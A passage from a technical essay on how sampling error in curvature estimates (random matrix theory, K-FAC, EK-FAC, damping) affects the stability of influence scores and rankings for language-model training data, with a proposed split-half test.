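Below the threshold, the overlap (v̂·v)² tends to zero as d and N grow, so v̂ contains almost no information about v. The largest sample eigenvalue stays at the Marchenko–Pastur edge, where it would be if v did not exist. Above the threshold, the limits are

largest sample eigenvalue → ℓ × (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)),

(v̂·v)² → (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

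*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits these formulas, in varying forms, to Johnstone and Lu, to Nadler and to Paul. It adds that ordinary principal component analysis can therefore fail even when the data are Gaussian. The formula gives the following overlaps.

| True eigenvalue ℓ | d/N = 0.1 | d/N = 0.5 | d/N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
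| 2 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

An overlap of 0.33 corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees between the estimated and true directions. When d/N is 4, v̂ is about 25 degrees from the true direction even if the eigenvalue is 20 times the background.

The tilt arises because, in a finite sample, the data along v correlate slightly with the data along each of the other d − 1 directions. Each accidental covariance is typically about √(ℓ/N) in size. It tilts v̂ toward the other direction by about √(ℓ/N)/(ℓ − 1), which is the covariance divided by the gap between the two eigenvalues. Each tilt is tiny, but a wide layer has thousands of them, and their squares add up to about γℓ/(ℓ − 1)². For ℓ = 5 and d/N = 0.1, this sum is 0.031, and the exact formula gives a loss of 0.030.

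The same threshold gives a minimum sample size. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) expresses it as a critical noise level, d/N = (ℓ − 1)². A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore needs more than 4,096 independent samples to detect a direction with twice the background variance, and more than 409,600 for one with 10% extra variance. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that as d/N goes to zero, every such direction becomes detectable and the transition disappears.

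The threshold is perfectly sharp only in the limit. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that for any fixed d and N, there is instead a growing probability of losing the true direction. This makes little difference at the widths of language models, because the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge by an amount of order d^(−2/3), or about 0.4% for a width of 4,096.

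Influence scores give the most weight to directions with unusually low curvature, which have their own threshold for recovery. When d is below N, a sample can recover a direction with a true eigenvalue below 1 only if that eigenvalue is less than 1 − √(d/N), which is 0.29 when d/N is 0.5. A direction v with a true eigenvalue of 0.2 is below this limit, but its sample eigenvalue is about 0.075, so an undamped inverse would give the estimated direction 2.7 times the correct weight for v. The overlap between the estimated direction and v is about 0.58.

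### The spectra of real activations

Researchers disagree about how well an identity covariance describes a language model's activations. *EigenTrack* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations from activation spectra, uses the Marchenko–Pastur law as its baseline. It argues that the law fits activations well because layer normalisation centres and rescales them, and because training leaves different coordinates only weakly correlated. But layer normalisation acts on one token at a time, fixing the mean and size of that token's vector across its coordinates. Two coordinates can still rise and fall together from token to token.

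Measurements of trained models suggest the opposite. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained models with 70 to 250 million parameters and feed-forward hidden widths from 512 to 6,144. They measured the centred version of A, which is the covariance of the activations that enter each feed-forward layer's second weight matrix. They report that the eigenvalues in typical models roughly follow a power law, with the kth largest proportional to k^(−α) and α between about 1.1 and 1.3. With α = 1.2 and a width of 3,072, the largest eigenvalue holds 22% of the variance and is about 15,000 times the smallest.

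Jha and Reagen computed each covariance from a single mini-batch of tokens, so sampling error may have exaggerated the steep decay somewhat. But Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) used far more data in *Spectral Lens* and also found tails that they could fit with power laws. For most of their 12-layer models, they measured activations of width 768 on 512 sequences of 65,536 tokens each, or about 34 million tokens in total. Even if correlation between tokens reduced the effective sample size a thousandfold, about 44 samples would remain for each dimension.

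There are also theoretical reasons to expect a power law. A few words are very common and most are rare, and *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) uses these frequencies to derive a power law for the covariance of token embeddings. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) prove in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that when a layer has random weights and a polynomial activation function, the covariance of its outputs has the same power-law exponent as the covariance of its inputs, apart from logarithmic corrections. Trained layers don't have random weights, so this result is only suggestive for them.

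### Effective rank and what it leaves out

A fast-decaying spectrum makes one kind of error much smaller. The operator norm of Σ̂ − Σ is the largest error that the estimate makes in the variance along any direction. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved that for Gaussian data its average is, up to constant factors,

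(largest eigenvalue of Σ) × max(√(r/N), r/N).

Here r is the effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The dimension d does not appear. For an identity covariance, r equals d, and for a power law with α = 1.2 and a width of 3,072, it is 4.6.

Jha and Reagen's measurements also imply a low effective rank. They report the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This ratio is never smaller than the effective rank r. Its median across layers was between 10 and 80 at every width they tried, so the effective rank of a typical layer was at most 80, even with thousands of dimensions.

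In the power-law example with N = 6,144, d/N is 0.5, and the estimate is excellent in operator norm. If we ignore the constant factor, the error is about 2.7% of the largest eigenvalue, compared with 71% for an identity covariance.

The same estimate is poor for inversion. An error of 2.7% of the largest eigenvalue is as big as the 20th eigenvalue, so the theorem does not guarantee the relative accuracy of the roughly 3,050 eigenvalues below it. The formula for the average inverse holds for every true covariance, so with d/N at 0.5 the undamped inverse is on average twice as large as it should be in every direction, however low the effective rank is.

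The decay does not help because a Gaussian vector with covariance Σ is Σ^(1/2) times a vector with identity covariance. The sample covariance is therefore Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance from the identity case, and its inverse contains W⁻¹ with all its noise. By Ostrowski's theorem, each sample eigenvalue is the true eigenvalue of the same rank times a factor between W's smallest and largest eigenvalues. The Marchenko–Pastur edges thus limit this factor for any true spectrum, here to between 0.09 and 2.91. Small eigenvalues can come close to the lower limit. In the power-law example, the bottom half of the spectrum varies by a factor of only 2.3, so the covariance in those 1,536 directions is much like a multiple of the identity.

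Eigenvectors also become unreliable further down the spectrum. The argument about accidental covariances works for any pair of directions, and for a power law the total leakage from the jth eigenvector into the others is roughly

π²j² / (3α²N),

as long as j is neither very small nor close to d. With α = 1.2 and 50,000 effective samples, the leakage reaches a tenth at about rank 47 and nearly a half at rank 100. Most of it goes to neighbours with almost the same eigenvalue, which changes the inverse very little. It matters more to someone who wants to interpret a single eigenvector.

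Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*, observed a similar decline in a small transformer trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They compared the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance with those of the Hessian for the query, key and value matrices. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.90 for the top five eigenvectors and about 0.1 for those ranked 180 to 200. Sampling error can't be the only cause, since the two matrices would differ even with unlimited data.

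### How well network data meet the assumptions

These theorems assume independent samples, but tokens from the same document are not independent. The effective number of tokens can differ between directions, so a layer has no single aspect ratio, and some eigenvalues will be noisier than we would calculate from one average value of N.

The Marchenko–Pastur law also assumes that vectors have similar lengths once one allows for the true covariance. With many independent entries this happens automatically, because large and small entries balance out. Output gradients can behave very differently. When a model is almost certain of the next token, the gradient is usually close to zero, and it is much larger when the model is unsure. Data made up of a random length times a random direction are elliptical, the type that *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* covers.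 If R is the length, the variance of the sample eigenvalues in the identity case grows from d/N to

(d/N) × (average of R⁴) / (average of R²)².

If nine in ten tokens have a gradient of nearly zero and the remaining gradients all have the same length, the last factor is 10, because only a tenth of the tokens contribute. Activations that have just passed through layer normalisation have nearly constant length, so this problem should affect S more than A.

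A single extreme token can cause a larger error. In the identity case with d/N = 0.1, suppose one activation vector is ten times as long as usual. Its squared length is about 100d, so it adds an eigenvalue of about 100d/N = 10 to the sample covariance. That is far above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 1.73, so it looks like a strong, easily recoverable direction, even though it comes from one token. Koltchinskii and Lounici's upper bound does not cover such data, because it requires tails about as light as a normal distribution's. Grosse and colleagues found power laws in their influence scores, which is a reason to doubt that gradients meet this requirement.

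A is also uncentred, whereas Koltchinskii and Lounici assume a mean of zero, and both sets of activation measurements were made with the mean subtracted. Leaving the mean in adds another direction with a large eigenvalue. If the squared length of the mean equals the total variance, the effective rank of A is at most 2, whatever the rest of the spectrum. The operator-norm error is then even smaller relative to the largest eigenvalue, but the small eigenvalues are no easier to estimate. The mean may well be large in practice. *MAC* (2025), a method for speeding up training, uses the mean activation to approximate the activation factor in K-FAC. It also reports that the eigenvalues of A largely determine the size of K-FAC's eigenvalues.

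Much less is known about the spectrum of gradients. *Spectral Lens* computes the gradient spectrum of each weight matrix from 512 whole-sequence gradients. The matrix it mainly examines has 589,824 weights in the 12-layer models, so at least 99.9% of the sample eigenvalues must be zero. These spectra can show whether a few directions dominate, but not how small the true eigenvalues become. They also describe the gradient of a whole weight matrix rather than S.

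Random matrix theory can still be useful when the overall spectrum looks nothing like the Marchenko–Pastur curve. In the thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) found that the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues in real networks follows random-matrix predictions, and built a theory of the Hessian on that local pattern. This supports using random matrix theory for fine-scale noise, but it doesn't determine the true spectrum.

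The true spectrum has to come from measurements of the model in question. *Spectral Lens* reports that models trained with different batch sizes had the same loss but different activation spectra. Width changes the spectrum too. Jha and Reagen found that the participation ratio grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.4 to 0.6, with a lot of scatter. An entropy-based count that includes weaker directions grew almost in proportion to the width. Wider layers mostly gained directions with little variance.

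The Marchenko–Pastur limit assumes that the mix of large and small eigenvalues stays the same as d grows. When that mix changes, keeping d/N constant does not keep every error constant. Suppose a developer doubles both the width of a layer and the fitting sample. For Gaussian data, the inflation of the undamped inverse stays the same, but the operator-norm error relative to the largest eigenvalue probably falls, because the effective rank grows more slowly than the sample. The larger model's curvature estimate would then score better on a test of only the strongest directions, even though its inverse is no more accurate.

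## From covariance error to changed scores and rankings

Errors in A, S and Λ matter to readers only if they change what an influence study reports. A study may report the size of a score, whether a training example supported or opposed the output, a ranking of many examples, or a short list of the top ones. Refitting the curvature on new text can change some of these results and barely affect others.

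### Four kinds of stability

Suppose a researcher fits the curvature matrix on two separate samples of text, then uses each version to score the same training examples against the same query. The model and its gradients stay fixed. The two sets of scores can differ in four ways.

| What may change | Measure | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a score | Standard deviation across refits, relative to the score | None |
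| Sign of a score | Share of examples with the same sign in both fits | 50% |
| Ranking of all examples | Spearman's rank correlation | 0 |
| Set of top k examples | Share of one top-k list that is also in the other | k divided by the number of examples |

Some papers compare top lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. This gives lower figures than the fraction of each list that is shared. Two lists of five that share four items have a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67, while the shared fraction is 4/5, or 0.80.

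*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) shows how much the measures can differ. It reports how 75 feature weights (not scores of training examples) changed when estimated from different samples of 2,000 prompts. About 77–80% of the weights kept their sign, and the cosine between the weight vectors was about 0.8. But the Jaccard index for the top five features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, which means the samples shared only two to four of the five. The sign agreement adds little evidence of stability beyond the cosine, because if two sets of normally distributed values have a mean of zero and a correlation of ρ, the share with matching signs is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is 80% when ρ is 0.8.

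Which items rank at the top is easier to reproduce than their order, as *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) found for items ranked on several attributes. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports ordinary correlations between two sets of influence scores and also the overlap between their top tenths, because people usually care most about the highly influential examples.

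### How an error in the covariance reaches a score

Write q for the query gradient, g for the training gradient and Σ for the true curvature matrix, so that the score is s = qᵀΣ⁻¹g. The estimate is Σ̂ = Σ + E, where E is the error. Multiplying out confirms that

Σ̂⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ − Σ⁻¹ E Σ̂⁻¹.

If E is small, replacing the last Σ̂⁻¹ with Σ⁻¹ makes a difference only of order E². Therefore

change in score ≈ −uᵀ E w, where u = Σ⁻¹q and w = Σ⁻¹g.

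With a single parameter, overestimating the curvature by 10% lowers the score by about 10%. With many parameters, only the part of the error that links the directions u and w affects the score to first order, even though the rest of the matrix could be quite wrong.

Now suppose that Σ̂ is the average of xxᵀ over N independent gradients x, which are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σ. Then uᵀΣ̂w is the average of N products (u·x)(w·x). The variance of a product of two such normal variables is the product of their variances plus the square of their covariance. Here the variance of u·x is uᵀΣu = qᵀΣ⁻¹q, which is the query's score with itself, or its self-influence. In the same way, the variance of w·x is the training example's self-influence, and the covariance is s. So with no damping and a small d/N,

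variance of the estimated score ≈ (query self-influence × example self-influence + s²) / N.

Cosmologists need the same calculation because they estimate the covariance of survey measurements from a limited number of simulated surveys. *Putting the Precision in Precision Cosmology* (Taylor, Joachimi and Kitching, 2012) gives the exact covariance of an inverted Gaussian sample covariance. Multiplying that formula by the two gradients gives the expression above when N is large. The formula also shows that when d is not small, the noise in a small score is about what the expression above gives with N − d in place of N, once we divide out the average inflation of the inverse.

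### The smallest score that a sample can resolve

Dividing the score by the square root of the two self-influences gives a normalised score r between −1 and 1. It is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients after multiplying both by Σ^(−1/2). Its standard error is √((1 + r²)/N), or about 1/√N for small r. A normalised score below this size is indistinguishable from zero. (Random projection has a similar-looking limit, which depends on the size of the projection instead of N.)

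For N = 10,000, the limit is 0.01. If the query's self-influence is 400 and the example's is 100, the standard error of the raw score is √(400 × 100 / 10,000) = 2. A score of 1 could easily be noise, while a score of 10 (r = 0.05) is five standard errors from zero.

A score of five standard errors would be convincing for an example chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence for the top example in a long list. If 5 million examples had true scores of zero and independent normal errors, the largest error would probably be about five standard errors. Heavy-tailed gradients also raise the limit. In the previous section's example, where nine in ten gradients are nearly zero and the rest have equal length, the standard error is about √10 times as large, which raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.03.

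The dimension seems to have disappeared from the formula, but it comes back when we consider typical examples. If the training gradients have covariance Σ, their average self-influence is d. The variance of true scores across examples is the query's self-influence. The noise variance of a typical score is therefore d/N times the variance of the scores themselves, or d/(N − d) times by the more exact formula. A little algebra then gives the correlation between scores from two independent fits:

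1 / (1 + d/(N − d)) = 1 − d/N.

The next table shows what this means if the scores are normally distributed. The first column gives the ratio d/N, which is the same for both fits.

| d/N | Correlation between fits | Same sign | Overlap of top 10% | Overlap of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 86% | 69% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 67% | 32% | 5% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, more than half of the top 0.1% would change. The comparison of empirical and true Fisher matrices by Dai and colleagues also needs careful interpretation for this reason. In their comparison, 97% of the top 60,000 sentences stayed the same, but these were the top 12% of the 500,000 sentences they scored. Normally distributed scores with the same rank correlation as in that comparison would overlap by about 96% for the top 60,000, but only about 90% for the top 50.

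In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved that the squared error of influence estimates falls at least as fast as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, once the sample size n is large enough. The proof covers a class of models that includes logistic regression, and simulations with nine input variables matched the rate.

Fisher and colleagues then fine-tuned two small transformers on training sets of different sizes n. On a question-answering task, the error fell tenfold as n rose from 40 to 300, faster than the theory requires. On a text-continuation task, the error was very noisy and hardly changed with n. They suggest that no single example should have much influence on such an open-ended task. This would fit with normalised scores too small to resolve. But changing n also changed the fine-tuned model, so the experiment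 doesn't isolate the error in the curvature.

### Why K-FAC and EK-FAC can do better

These calculations are for someone who estimates a full covariance matrix, and they are too pessimistic for K-FAC. Consider a query and a training example that each consist of a single token. Their gradients are then outer products, and the K-FAC score is the product of two smaller scores:

(a_qᵀ A⁻¹ a_g) × (δ_qᵀ S⁻¹ δ_g).

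Suppose both factors have a normalised value of 0.1, so that r is 0.01. With N = 10,000, an estimate from the full covariance would have a standard error about as large as the score itself. K-FAC instead estimates each factor with a standard error of about 0.01. If these errors are independent, the product of the factors has a standard error of about 0.0014, which puts the score seven standard errors from zero. K-FAC is more precise here because it uses every token to estimate both factors, A regardless of the token's output gradient and S regardless of its activations.

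Pooling introduces bias because it assumes that activations and output gradients are independent, which they are not. If this assumption shifts the normalised score by 0.005, quadrupling the sample halves the noise from 0.0014 to 0.0007 but leaves the 0.005 shift unchanged. Hong and colleagues separate this kind of structural error, which more text does not remove, into the effects of replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, ignoring curvature between layers, and factoring each layer's block.

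EK-FAC re-estimates the variance along each pair of eigenvectors, which corrects some of this bias but adds new noise. If the gradient components are normally distributed, each variance has a relative standard error of √(2/N), as an earlier section noted, which is 1.4% for N = 10,000 sequences. For any component c with a mean of zero, the formula is

√((k − 1)/N), where k = (average of c⁴) / (average of c²)².

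A normal distribution has a k of 3. For a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has moderately heavy tails, k is 9 and the error is 2.8%. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, k is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. This may well happen in practice, because the fitted distribution of scores has an infinite fourth moment for most of the queries that Grosse and colleagues studied.

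A score adds up contributions from many directions, so errors in the individual variances partly average out. Suppose a million directions each contribute +1 or −1 unit, and the total is 10,000 units. If each contribution has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.4%, the standard deviation of the total is 0.014 × √1,000,000 = 14 units. This is 0.14% of the score, compared with 1.4% if the whole score came from one direction.

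These figures take the eigenvectors as given. Errors in the eigenvectors mix directions and make the scores noisier, by an amount that depends on the spectra of A and S and on the particular gradients. EK-FAC has no simple resolution limit like the one for a full covariance, so refitting on fresh text is useful.

### Errors that cancel in a ranking

All the scores for a query use the same vector, Σ̂⁻¹q, so any error in that vector affects all of them, and affects similar examples in similar ways. The average inflation of the inverse is the extreme case, since it multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

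The variance formula also covers comparisons. Replacing g with the difference g − h gives the noise in the gap between the scores of two training examples:

(query self-influence × self-influence of g − h + (gap in scores)²) / N.

When two passages have equal self-influence and small scores, the gap between their scores is 1.4 times as noisy as either score if the passages are unrelated, but only 0.45 times as noisy if their normalised score with each other is 0.9. Near-duplicates still aren't easy to rank, because their true scores are also close together. We can order two passages from the sample only if the normalised score of their difference exceeds about 1/√N.

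When several passages could substitute for one another, it makes more sense to measure the influence of the group as a whole. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested this on models for tabular data, whose synthetic training tasks came from known generating mechanisms. Adding up influence by mechanism raised stability across random seeds and checkpoints from 0.85 to 0.91, and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK, another attribution method. The paper also notes that two attribution methods can each be reproducible but disagree about which tasks matter.

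### Heavy tails protect the top of the list

The top of a ranking is often more stable than the middle. In *Modeling the variability of rankings*, Hall and Miller (2010) ranked 2,000 genes by their association with colon tumours, using 62 tissue samples. The average 90% prediction interval for a gene's rank covered 1,400 places, but the top four genes were much more stable. Extreme values tend to be farther apart than middling ones, so noise reorders the middle first.

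The gaps between the top scores depend on the tail of the distribution. For each query, Grosse and colleagues fitted a power law to the top 500 of over 5 million scores. The three heaviest tails had exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of eight queries, including the one with an exponent of 2.57, but the fit for the shutdown query (2.28) was good. These exponents describe the density, since the paper's statements about infinite moments would not follow otherwise. For the shutdown query, the number of sequences with a score above x therefore falls as x^(−1.28), and the kth largest score is roughly proportional to k^(−0.78).

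By this rule, the top score is typically about 1.7 times the second, the 10th is 8% above the 11th, and the 100th is 0.8% above the 101st. If each refit added independent errors of about 5% to the scores, the top sequence would usually keep its place, the 10th and 11th would often swap, and the exact order around rank 100 would be close to random.

The set of top sequences would still be stable. Only 6% of the top 500 scores lie within 5% of the cutoff, so two refits would share about 96% of their top 500 sequences. If the scores were normally distributed, 53% would lie that close to the cutoff, and with the same amount of noise two refits would share only about 61%.

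Ruis and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared two implementations of EK-FAC. They scored 4,656 training documents for each of 32 queries with their own code and with a public library. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.993, and their top-50 lists shared an average of 46.7 documents. If the scores were normally distributed with that correlation, the lists would share about 44. The test used one model and one dataset, so it provides little evidence about noise from the choice of fitting text.

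Hall and Miller also work out how many of the top items keep their exact ranks. If the tails are light, this count grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of measurements and hardly depends on how many items there are. If the tails follow a power law, adding items increases the count, because new extreme values appear with wide gaps between them. With the exponent for the shutdown query, scanning ten times as many sequences would nearly double the number of reliable ranks.

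That may be too optimistic for influence scores, because the theory assumes that errors are about the same size for every item. The variance formula implies that examples with long gradients have noisier scores. If some examples rank at the top mainly because their gradients are long, their scores will have larger errors as well as wide gaps between them.

Most of the total influence may be in the part of the ranking that noise reorders. For the 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences held 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They suspect that influence is more concentrated than this, because random positive and negative scores should cancel, but the total counts only the positive ones. Noise in the curvature estimate would inflate the total in the same way.

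### A split-half test

Researchers can measure how much the fitting sample matters by dividing it in two:

1. Randomly assign whole documents to two halves, and keep near-copies together so that the halves are independent.
2. Fit A, S and Λ separately on each half, with the same damping.
3. Multiply each query gradient by both inverses, and score the same candidate examples with each result.
4. Compare the top k examples, where k is the number that the study will show or analyse. Also report the rank correlation, the sign agreement and the relative change in the top scores.
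5. Compare both top lists with one from plain gradient dot products.

The last step guards against a false pass. Heavy damping can make refits agree almost perfectly by removing nearly all of the curvature correction, as in the earlier example with 32 gradients. If the two halves agree with each other no better than with the plain dot product, the test shows only that the gradients are fixed.

The test adds little work to computing the training gradients, the most compute-intensive part of an influence study, because each gradient can be used in two dot products instead of one. The main additional requirements are a second set of eigenvectors and the space to store it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the saved EK-FAC fit for a model with 2.8 billion parameters takes up 41 GiB.

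Each half is smaller than the full sample, so the test overstates the noise in the final scores. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to sample size, the standard deviation of the difference between two halves is twice that of the difference between full-sample and unlimited-sample scores. So if 10% of the top list changes between halves, about 5% of the full-sample list is probably wrong because of sampling error. If the halves have a correlation of r, the full-sample scores have a correlation of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the unlimited-sample scores, by a standard formula from psychometrics. For r = 0.8, this is 0.94. The ordinary correlation is unreliable for very heavy-tailed scores, because a few extreme examples can determine it. Repeating the test with quarters of the sample would show whether the noise falls at the expected rate.

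Two halves of the same corpus share its peculiarities, so the test can't show whether the corpus was a good choice. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* notes that EK-FAC's predictions change when the distribution of the fitting data shifts. The estimates from both halves also share K-FAC's structural bias, so the test can't detect that either.

The test also does not cover randomness in training, which several papers have found to be large. *f-INE* (2025) reports inconsistent influence scores across random seeds, and *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) finds that noise from initialisation and batch order often dominates attribution values. Retraining the model between the two fits would mix this noise with the error in the covariance. To find out whether they used enough text, researchers should therefore keep the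 model fixed and change only the fitting sample.

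## What damping does to estimation noise

Damping serves two purposes in an influence score, and a single λ usually controls both. It penalises moving the model's weights far from their current values, which is part of what the score means. It also limits the harm from small eigenvalues that are badly estimated from a finite sample. The penalty would still make sense with unlimited data, but the protection against noise should matter less as the fitting sample grows.

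### A penalty for moving the weights

The damped score predicts the PBRF, the result of further training with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². Bae and colleagues compare this penalty to early stopping. Under this comparison, the damped score describes roughly how gradient descent would respond to a changed dataset over a limited number of steps. In a direction with curvature h, T steps of size η move the weights by (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h per unit of gradient, while the damped formula gives 1/(h + λ). Both are close to 1/h in sharp (high-curvature) directions. In very flat directions, gradient descent gives ηT and the damped formula gives 1/λ, so a λ of 0.01 resembles about 1,000 steps of size 0.1.

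*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reaches the same formula through probability. It treats the weights as random, with a quadratic penalty for moving away from their current values, and considers the covariance between the loss on a training example and the query output. To leading order, this covariance is the damped influence score, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

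Researchers disagree about whether damping makes a score less accurate. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) treats the undamped inverse as correct, so a large λ makes the computation more stable but adds bias. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates against the PBRF, which has the same λ built in. On that view, a large λ specifies a smaller change to the model rather than adding bias. As more data improves the estimate, the ideal λ falls to zero if the target is the undamped inverse, but should stay at the value the researcher chose if the target is the PBRF.

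### A cap on the weight of any direction

Without damping, a sample eigenvalue near zero gives its direction an almost unlimited weight. With damping, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

In the earlier example with an identity covariance and d/N = 0.5, the eigenvalues of the undamped inverse ran from 0.34 to 12. With λ = 1 they run from 0.26 to 0.92, while the true covariance would make them all 0.5. The largest is 3.6 times the smallest, compared with 34 times before damping.

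With a hundred times as much data, the undamped values would range only from 0.87 to 1.16. There would be little noise to control, but a λ of 1 would still pull the scores toward plain gradient dot products, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives as the limit for very large λ.

### Effective damping

A finite sample also changes how strongly λ acts. Let Σ be the true covariance, with eigenvalues σᵢ, and let Σ̂ be the estimate from N independent samples. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derive an approximation for large d and N that can be rearranged as

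average of (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (κ/λ) × (Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The effective damping κ solves

κ = λ + (κ/N) × D(κ), where D(κ) = Σᵢ σᵢ/(σᵢ + κ).

D is the effective dimension, a count of the directions that damping leaves largely unchanged. Because D is positive, κ is larger than λ. On average, then, a finite sample damps the true covariance more than the researcher intended and multiplies the result by κ/λ.

A short argument shows where the formula comes from. Write R for (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, and let x be one of the sample vectors. This vector contributed xxᵀ/N to Σ̂, which raised the estimated curvature along x. Let R₋ be the damped inverse computed without x. The standard formula for adding a single outer product gives

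Rx = R₋x / (1 + t), where t = xᵀR₋x/N.

In high dimension, t is nearly the same for every sample vector. Since R₋ does not depend on x, averaging over the samples replaces xxᵀ with Σ, and so Σ̂R ≈ ΣR/(1 + t). By definition Σ̂R + λR = I. Substituting gives

R ≈ (1 + t) × (Σ + (1 + t)λI)⁻¹,

which is the result above with κ = (1 + t)λ. The equation for κ follows because t is about the trace of ΣR divided by N, or (κ/λ) × D(κ)/N.

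*Ridge Regression* (2019) writes the same approximation as (cΣ + λI)⁻¹, where c = λ/κ. In this form, the damping stays at λ and the true curvature appears to shrink.

If N is larger than d, κ approaches zero as λ does, and κ/λ approaches 1/(1 − d/N), which is the inflation of the undamped inverse described in the section on sample covariances. If d is larger than N, κ stays above a positive minimum however small λ becomes.

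### A worked example

Suppose half of the true eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1, with d/N = 2 and λ = 0.1. The equation becomes

κ = 0.1 + κ × (1.9/(1.9 + κ) + 0.1/(0.1 + κ)),

and its positive solution is about 0.70. With unlimited data, the flat directions would have a weight of 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5 and the sharp ones 1/(1.9 + 0.1) = 0.5, a ratio of 10. With this sample, the ratio of the average weights is (1.9 + 0.70)/(0.1 + 0.70), or about 3.3. Both weights are also too large, at about 8.7 and 2.7, because κ/λ is about 7.

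The next table keeps λ at 0.1 and changes only the amount of data.

| d/N | κ | κ/λ | Weight of flat directions relative to sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 24 | 1.7 |

When data are scarce, lowering λ cannot bring the ratio back to 10. With d/N = 2, κ never falls below √0.19, about 0.44, so the ratio stays below 4.4 for every positive λ. Restoring it would require more data or some assumption about the covariance.

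Researchers can estimate κ without knowing the true covariance. Atanasov and colleagues show that the sample's own effective dimension at λ is about equal to D(κ), which gives

κ ≈ λ / (1 − (sample effective dimension)/N).

If d is 10,000 and N is 5,000 in the example, the sample's effective dimension is about 4,280 and the formula gives 0.70. Anyone who has already computed the eigenvalues could report κ next to λ with very little extra computation.

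These formulas assume independent samples from one distribution. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) extends them to Gaussian samples that are correlated with one another, as tokens in a document are. Its equation implies that correlation raises κ. But the theory assumes the same pattern of correlation in every direction, which is unlikely for text. If the samples come from sources with different variances, a single κ may not be enough. *High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data* (2024) replaces it with a diagonal matrix, with a separate value for each coordinate.

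### One constant for two jobs

Suppose a researcher has a finite sample but wants the scores that unlimited data would give at λ = 0.1. Should the researcher also use λ = 0.1 when inverting the curvature estimate?

The answer depends on how noisy the scores are as well as on their average. A companion formula for products of two damped inverses, which Atanasov and colleagues also give, makes it possible to calculate the noise. If training gradients have covariance Σ, the correlation between scores from two independent fits is

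1 − D₂/N, where D₂ = Σᵢ (σᵢ/(σᵢ + κ))².

Without damping, this reduces to the 1 − d/N of the previous section. For the covariance in the worked example, and queries with the same covariance Σ, the finite-sample scores have the following correlations with the scores the researcher wants.

| d/N | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | No curvature correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

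With plenty of data, the λ that defines the question also gives the best scores. With little data, a λ ten times larger does better at answering the original question, and ignoring the curvature does better still. (Plain dot products do well here because a typical gradient has 95% of its squared length in the sharp directions, which all have the same true curvature.)

A λ chosen to control noise has to depend on N, unlike one chosen to set how local a change the scores describe. Raising λ until the scores look stable usually changes what they mean. This complicates comparisons between models. If a wider model needs more damping because its covariances are noisier, its scores describe a more local change than the smaller model's.

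One could argue that λ should simply be tuned for the best ranking, because most people read a ranked list of passages, so only the order matters, and the sizes of influence scores are unreliable anyway. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) write in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that influence functions capture the qualitative effect of removing data but often underestimate its size, especially in high dimension.

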